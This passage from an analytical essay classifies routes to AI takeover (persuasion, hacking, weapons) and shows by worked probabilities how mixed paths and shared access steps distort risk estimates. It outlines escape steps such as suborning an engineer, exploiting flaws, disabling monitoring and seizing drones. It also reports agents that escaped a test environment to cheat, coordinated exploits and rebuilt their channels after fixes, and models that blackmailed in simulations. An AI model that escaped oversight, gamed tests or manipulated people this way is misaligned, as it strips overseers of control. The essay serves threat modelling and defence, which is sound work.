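A persuasion campaign has to reach people, and sometimes it does so with an account or a document that belongs to somebody else. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, allow for this in a kill chain that covers propaganda, fraud, espionage and harassment. Both worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Hutchins had earlier co-written the Lockheed Martin kill chain. The Meta version has ten phases:

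1. Acquiring assets, such as email addresses, accounts or an office
2. Disguising assets, for example with stolen profile pictures
3. Gathering information
4. Coordinating and planning
5. Testing platforms' defences
6. Evading detection
7. Indiscriminate engagement, which means posting without trying to reach anyone in particular
8. Targeted engagement
9. Compromising assets, which means trying to get into other people's accounts or information
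10. Enabling longevity, which means surviving exposure or removal

The ninth phase includes both human and technical steps. An operation might install malware on a server, or persuade the administrators of a social media group to give a stranger the same role, who then removes everyone else. Operations can skip phases, so a persuasion campaign doesn't have to break into anything.

Nimmo and Hutchins describe one influence campaign that involved hacking and another that apparently didn't. In 2016, Russian military intelligence phished for the credentials of people connected with Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, used them to enter a server, installed malware and copied files. It then used stolen material for persuasion, publishing it on a website called DCLeaks, promoting it on social media and sending it to people who didn't know who was behind it. In 2020, a fake news outlet called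 PeaceData, run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, recruited real freelance writers and paid them for articles. Nimmo and Hutchins list no evidence that PeaceData compromised any accounts.

They warn that an analyst who examines a mixed operation with a model built for one kind of threat may miss important parts of it. For example, the team that handles hacking might close the case once the intruders are out of the server, just as the stolen emails start to influence voters.

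TakeOverBench's scenario *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* also mixes persuasion with cyberattack. Its description includes social engineering, and the page cites Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. That campaign apparently deceived nobody at the target organisations, so it is better evidence about cyberattack than about persuading people.

### Cyberattacks that lead to weapons

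An AI system that controlled many computers would not automatically control a country. If it shut down the power grid, it would still have to coerce people into meeting its demands as a last step, or find some way to stop them from repairing the grid.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how an attacker with strong cyber capabilities could take control of autonomous robots that an army had already deployed. Controlling a fraction of the army might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. The paper is about people who use AI to seize power, but a misaligned AI system might take similar steps. This scenario starts as a cyberattack and ends with control of weapons, so it could be classed as either a cyber route or a weapons route to takeover.

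Forethought also explains how technical steps could replace human ones in politics. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them, so those people have some power to refuse. A ruler who replaced them with loyal AI systems would no longer have to persuade, bribe or threaten them. But this assumes AI can do these jobs and that governments and armies have already given it many of them.

A model would have a similar choice of means for self-proliferation. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that it could escape by exploiting a software flaw or by "suborning an engineer", then pay for computing power by doing online work or carrying out ransomware attacks. Neither choice would depend on whether the model later planned to rely on persuasion or weapons.

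### What weapons acquisition needs from people

Weapons differ greatly, but acquiring one usually involves a few broad stages. At each stage, an AI system might lack something that people could supply.

| Broad stage | What the AI system might lack | Whose cooperation it might need | What might make that cooperation unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Specialist expertise | A specialist | A model with the same expertise |
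| Materials | Restricted goods and equipment | A supplier | Little, for goods that exist only in physical form |
| Production | A laboratory or factory, and hands | Technical staff | Highly automated facilities |
| Use | Access or authority | Someone who controls a weapon | A break-in to a computer-controlled weapon |

To get this help, the AI system would have to deceive people about the purpose of the work, or persuade, bribe or coerce them into doing it anyway. The weapons route therefore includes steps that depend on people, unless the AI system can do without all four kinds of cooperation.

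A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could replace the leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. Specialists could then no longer stop the team by refusing to help, although the team would still need materials and staff.

Evidence from biology suggests that knowledge and production are separate obstacles. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those who used an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol as those with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multi-stage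 work.

Newer AI has made more progress on design. In August 2026, researchers reported using specialised models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested almost 300 of them, and 16 worked. The models did much of the designing, but the rest of the work required expert researchers and a well-equipped laboratory. The physical obstacles to nuclear weapons are greater still, and OpenAI says they include access to fissile material and specialised equipment.

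### Reasons to keep the labels

Persuasion, cyber and weapons abilities need very different tests. A computer can often check whether an exploit works, so developers can run thousands of cyber tests automatically, but they need people to measure manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) recruits participants, records their attitudes and randomly assigns them to a comparison without AI or to one of two kinds of steering by AI. Afterwards, it measures their attitudes and behaviour and debriefs them. Weapons tests may need a laboratory and scientists who can judge the results. A single test of all three abilities would be slow, expensive and hard to run safely, and if a model failed, developers wouldn't know which ability it lacked.

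Defences also differ. Google recommends the same level of protection against theft for models that reach its CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds, but for different reasons. It considers some CBRN threats hard to defend against, but thinks the people a model would help most are unlikely to have the skill to steal it. It expects automated defences and changes in people's behaviour to help against cyberattacks. It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly, which leaves time for a social response. Checking these expectations takes a biologist for CBRN, a network defender for cyber and somebody who studies political influence for manipulation.

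OpenAI argues that companies can often deal with manipulation better by watching for it after release than by testing for it beforehand. This is plausible for propaganda, whose effect depends on who sees it and how they react. It is less convincing for an AI system that needs to win over a single engineer, because there may be no visible campaign to detect.

Simple categories also let a company act before it understands every possible scenario. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. The announcement would have taken much longer if the company had first needed to work out how hacking would combine with persuasion and weapons.

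Finally, a label can refer to the source of power that people would have to overcome. If an AI system's control rested on weapons, people would have to disable or survive them, but if it rested on the support of people the system had deceived, exposing the deception might be enough. How the system first escaped its developer's computers would matter much less by then.

### Abilities that are more dangerous together

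Testing an AI system's persuasion and hacking separately can make it look safer than it is. Suppose the system has to get past two barriers, the first guarded by a person and the second by software. Persuasion is the main way past the first and hacking the main way past the second, though each has a small chance of working on the other barrier.

| Means | Chance at the first barrier | Chance at the second barrier | Chance of passing both |
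|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Hacking only | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Either means at each barrier | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The last row assumes that the attempts are independent and that the system can try both means at each barrier. The chance that both fail is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the system gets past each barrier with probability 0.64.

An evaluator who considered only a pure persuasion route and a pure hacking route would give each a 6% chance of success, and about a 12% chance that at least one succeeds. The system's actual chance of success is 41%. The difference comes from mixed paths, mainly the one where the system persuades the person and then hacks the software. The models in Anthropic's blackmail simulations followed a mixed path.

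Shevlane and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this mistake. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its combined capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. But to apply the rule, the developer has to know which combinations are enough, and a list of separate scores doesn't provide that.

### A shared step counted three times

Treating the routes as separate can also make takeover look more likely than it is. Suppose all three routes begin with the same access step, in which an AI system escapes its developer's control and finds enough computing power to keep running, and this step has a 0.3 chance of success. Each route then has its own second step, such as winning over officials, disabling infrastructure or obtaining a weapon. Each second step has a 0.5 chance of success, independently of the others.

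Each route succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the three routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 0.39.

This is wrong because the access step either succeeds for all three routes or fails for all three. If the system gets access, the chance that at least one of the three later steps works is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The chance of takeover is therefore 0.3 × 0.875, or about 0.26. The mistaken estimate is almost 50% higher. In an attack tree, an AND node would join the access step to an OR node containing the three later steps.

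The error grows with the number of routes people list. With ten routes like these, the mistaken method gives 0.80. The correct figure is still just under 0.30, because a system that never gets access can't use any of the extra routes.

The mistake also affects the choice of defences.

| Defence | Estimate if the routes are treated as independent | Estimate with the shared step counted once |
|---|---|---|
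| None | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Close one route completely | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Halve the chance of access | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Closing one route reduces the risk by about four percentage points, rather than the roughly 11 it appears to, because a system with access can still try the other two. Halving the chance of access halves the risk. A government that put all its effort into preventing biological attacks, for example, would gain much less protection against takeover than it expected, though it might have other good reasons to prevent them.

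Real routes probably don't share exactly the same first step, since access to a power company's network is different from access to a laboratory. If each route had its own access step, but these steps tended to succeed or fail together, the answer would probably lie between 0.26 and 0.39. The calculation also assumes that the system can try all three routes. If its first failure alerted people, it might never get to try the others, and the risk would be lower.

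An estimate based on separate routes could overlook mixed paths, which would make it too low, and count a shared step more than once, which would make it too high. Adding a safety margin isn't enough to correct it, because nobody would know which error was larger without drawing the paths.

The requirements TakeOverBench lists for both its persuasion and weapons scenarios are good places to look for shared steps, and so are the permissions people give AI systems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. This could hinder a takeover attempt by any route. But they warn that an advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more. A technical limit on permissions would then depend on a person, just as Harrow's export rule depended on the sales manager.

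### Other ways to label a scenario

A misaligned AI system could persuade an engineer to connect it to the internet, then break into a military network, take control of armed drones and use them to force a government to obey it. This scenario involves persuasion, hacking, weapons and coercion, so which route to takeover it counts as depends on the rule used to classify it.

If the label names whatever gives the system decisive power, this is a weapons scenario. That label is useful for planning a response, since people would have to deal with the drones, but it leaves out the engineer, who could have prevented the attack by refusing. The label may also be debatable, because the drones give the system power over the government only if the government gives in.

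Labelling by the scarcest step means naming the step that is hardest for the system to complete or replace. CSIS recommends a similar approach for judging dangerous capabilities. It compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and asks which of the other rungs AI can supply and which would remain missing. A state with its own laboratories lacks different things from a novice, so a model that is decisive for one may be useless to the other.

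In the drone scenario, the scarcest step might be breaking into the military network. If somebody then discovered a flaw in that network, the scarcest step might become persuading the engineer, and the scenario's label would change even though the plan had not. The scarcest step is therefore a poor basis for a scenario's permanent name, though it is a good guide to where defenders should spend money this year.

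A table of stages against means can show the whole path. It resembles the plane on which Katos and colleagues plot human and technical stages, but also includes physical means.

| Stage | Through people | Through computers | Through physical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape the developer's control | Win over an engineer | Exploit a flaw | Unlikely this early |
| Gain resources | Hire workers or extort money | Steal computing power | Control a data centre |
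| Gain decisive power | Win over officials | Take over existing weapons | Build new weapons |
| Keep that power | Persuade people to accept it | Disable monitoring | Threaten force |

The drone scenario starts in the first column, moves to the second and ends in the third. A different scenario might start with the same engineer and end with a persuaded head of state. Putting both in the table would show that they share a step, so nobody would count it twice. A safety team could also add its separate test results to the table and look for paths that combine a model's strengths.

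Filling in the table takes more work than assigning a label, and some steps fit two columns. Threatening people with drones, for example, requires both the drones and people who are frightened of them. The table also doesn't provide the probabilities, but it is the best basis for an estimate because it is the only one of the three methods that shows mixed paths and shared steps. Once somebody has drawn the path, the final lever is still a reasonable short name for the scenario.

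Stix and colleagues classify loss of control without reference to the means used. They rated 12 scenarios from published work by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop. They then used these ratings to define three degrees of loss of control, ranging from deviations that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction. The classification helps a government decide which scenarios deserve the most attention, but not which step to block.

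### How far evidence from company intrusions carries over

Evidence from company intrusions applies most directly to the early stages of a takeover, because an AI system trying to escape or gather resources would probably have to break into the same kinds of networks that criminals do. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without a person choosing the target. According to CSIS, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of OpenAI's test environment and were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

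In the weeks before the break-in, according to a timeline CSIS also cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on impossible tasks. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their means of communication. The agents' actions were aimed at getting test answers, not power, so the incident is strong evidence that AI systems can complete technical steps nobody asked for, but weak evidence that they would attempt a takeover.

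The usual intrusion is also a poor comparison because the attacker starts outside the company, as Harrow's did. A misaligned AI system may start inside with a legitimate account, so it might not need to gain initial access. Anthropic is particularly concerned that AI systems used within AI companies might influence how developers train successor systems and tamper with evidence about safety. Dishonest employees, such as the North Korean IT workers Mandiant investigated, are a closer comparison than an attacker who phones a help desk.

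The percentages in incident reports don't apply well to AI takeover, because they reflect criminals who mostly want money and can choose among thousands of victims. If Harrow's help desk had been careful, a thief could have moved on to another haulage company. An AI system that needed a particular military network couldn't switch targets, and the network's guards would probably be harder to fool than an average help desk. On the other hand, the system might run many copies of itself and have no fear of prison. These differences don't all push the percentages in the same direction, so Verizon's and Mandiant's figures are no guide to how often a takeover would depend on deceiving somebody.

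Fast progress in cyberattacks also doesn't imply equally fast progress on the other routes. According to CSIS, cyber capabilities have advanced so quickly because whole operations take place online and because developers can easily check whether code works, which makes coding a good skill to train. Political influence needs an audience and weapons need materials, so a model that can break into a company's systems may still be unable to win an election or equip a laboratory.

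Attacks like those on Clorox and Co-op differ most from an AI takeover in their outcome. OpenAI counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Clorox attack, for which the company claims $380 million, is well below that threshold, and even an incident several times as costly would be far from a takeover. Companies also recover with outside help. While Co-op was recovering, the police, its suppliers and the rest of the country were still working normally.

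AI can also speed up recovery. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. But a takeover would have to defeat that kind of recovery everywhere at once, and no intrusion at a company has tested whether an attacker could do that. More relevant evidence would come from exercises in which governments, network operators and AI companies lose several systems at the same time, especially if some participants receive false instructions from accounts they trust.
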